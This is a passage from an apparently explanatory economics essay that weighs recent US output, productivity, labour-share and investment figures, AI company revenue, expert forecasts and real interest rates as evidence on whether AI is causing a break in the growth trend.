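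Statisticians first estimated US third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then raised the figure to 4.3 percent. Software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians revised software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). If software prices rise less than statisticians had thought, the same spending counts as more output. Such revisions will probably matter more as AI changes what software can do. The next estimate is due on 23 December.

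Output per hour is a better guide to technology. In US nonfarm businesses, it rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019.

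This could be the beginning of a trend break, but it is too early to tell. With normal yearly variation, a rise of 0.7 points would take about 33 years of data to reach two standard errors, and there are fewer than seven. The new rate is also no faster than the 2.3 percent average from 1947 to 2007. The comparison starts in 2019, before most firms could use generative AI, so AI cannot explain all of the improvement.

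Other details of the figures are mixed:

- Workers received 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. This fits Nordhaus's test for a rising capital share, but the remaining 47 percent is far below the 80 percent at which growth starts to accelerate in his example.
- Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for all businesses outside farming. One quarter proves little, but Nordhaus's best test requires faster productivity growth across many industries.

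A break in the growth trend is therefore not yet detectable. Explosive growth is plainly absent.

The same figures are even less informative about the long wave. Korotayev and Tsirel offer two readings of the 2008 crisis. Under one of them, a slow phase would be due now, so faster American productivity growth would be weak evidence against the wave. But the same growth would fit the upswing that Grinin and colleagues forecast for the 2020s, so nobody can yet say whether the wave has changed.

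### Construction and invention

Some of the current growth comes from building AI hardware. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics attributes the third quarter's growth partly to a "rampant AI boom" and expects growth to depend increasingly on capital spending. The official release does not give AI investment's share of growth.

Suppose, for example, that spending on data centers is 2 percent of GDP and rises by half in a year, adding 1 percentage point to growth. If half of the extra spending goes on imported chips, the contribution falls to half a point, because GDP counts only domestic production. If spending stays at its new level the following year, it adds nothing to growth, even though companies are still building as much. If it falls back to its old level, it subtracts from growth.

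Construction adds to growth only while it keeps expanding, whereas a trend break from invention would continue after construction levelled off. Total factor productivity should help to distinguish the two, but to be evidence of a trend break, it would need to rise outside the industries that make chips and run data centers, and for longer than a building boom lasts.

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and co-authors (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three. That is a little under half a percentage point of productivity growth a year, roughly what an ordinary useful technology might add. Executives may not know their firm's exact productivity,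 but so many of them would probably notice a very large gain.

Consumers may benefit more than the output figures show. When Brynjolfsson and co-authors asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, the implied value was well above the revenue of the companies that provide them.

Revenue growth at the leading AI companies has accelerated sharply. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that their revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, excluding Google's Gemini. Most of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. For example, if one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows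 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

That revenue can still strengthen the feedback loop by paying for more chips and researchers, long before AI has much effect on GDP. So far, investors supply most of the money that AI companies spend, so the loop also depends on what investors expect.

### What forecasters and investors expect

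Forecasts of AI progress are much bolder than forecasts of growth. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

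By contrast, the executives expect only modest gains. The forecasters in the survey that Davidson cited expected growth to stay near 2 percent, but they answered before today's AI systems existed. Both groups could be right about growth even if the AI forecasts are right, because better AI research might not raise output quickly.

Financial markets offer a different kind of forecast, because investors lose money if they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that expected explosive growth should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Expecting human extinction would have the same effect, since savings would then be useless.

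In the standard model, the real rate is

r = ρ + θg

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. With θ at 1, certain growth of 30 percent instead of 2 percent would raise the real rate by 28 points. The three economists also found, using surveys from many countries, that higher expected growth does go with higher long-term real rates. When they first made the argument, in early 2023, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

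The test is much weaker if investors think explosive growth is possible but unlikely. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent for 15 years and might then jump to 30 percent for the next 15. With θ at 1, the model gives the following increases in the real rate on a 30-year loan.

| Chance of explosive growth | Increase in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.3 |
| 50 percent | 2.2 |
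| 100 percent | 12.1 |

The increase is small at first because a lender cares most about futures in which money is scarce, and growth stays at 2 percent in nine cases out of ten. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide a rise of 0.3 points. High real rates would be evidence about AI only if most investors took explosive growth very seriously.

There are other objections. Investors who expect an explosion may have too little money to move the market, and they could wait many years for the bet to pay off. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would lower rates even if average income were about to soar. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term bond yields fell, on average, around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Chow and his co-authors would expect yields to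 rise if each release had made explosive growth seem more likely.

Ten-year American government bonds that protect against inflation yielded roughly 2 percent in 2025, about the same as in the mid-2000s. Those yields show no sign that investors were confident of explosive growth, but they are compatible with many investors giving it a 10 percent chance. Interest rates since then are harder to interpret, because a rise in market rates could easily reflect inflation and the central bank's response to it. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve raised its rate in September 2026, for the first time in three years, and left it unchanged in October. Consumer prices had risen by 3.6 percent over the year to September, and war with Iran had pushed up energy prices.
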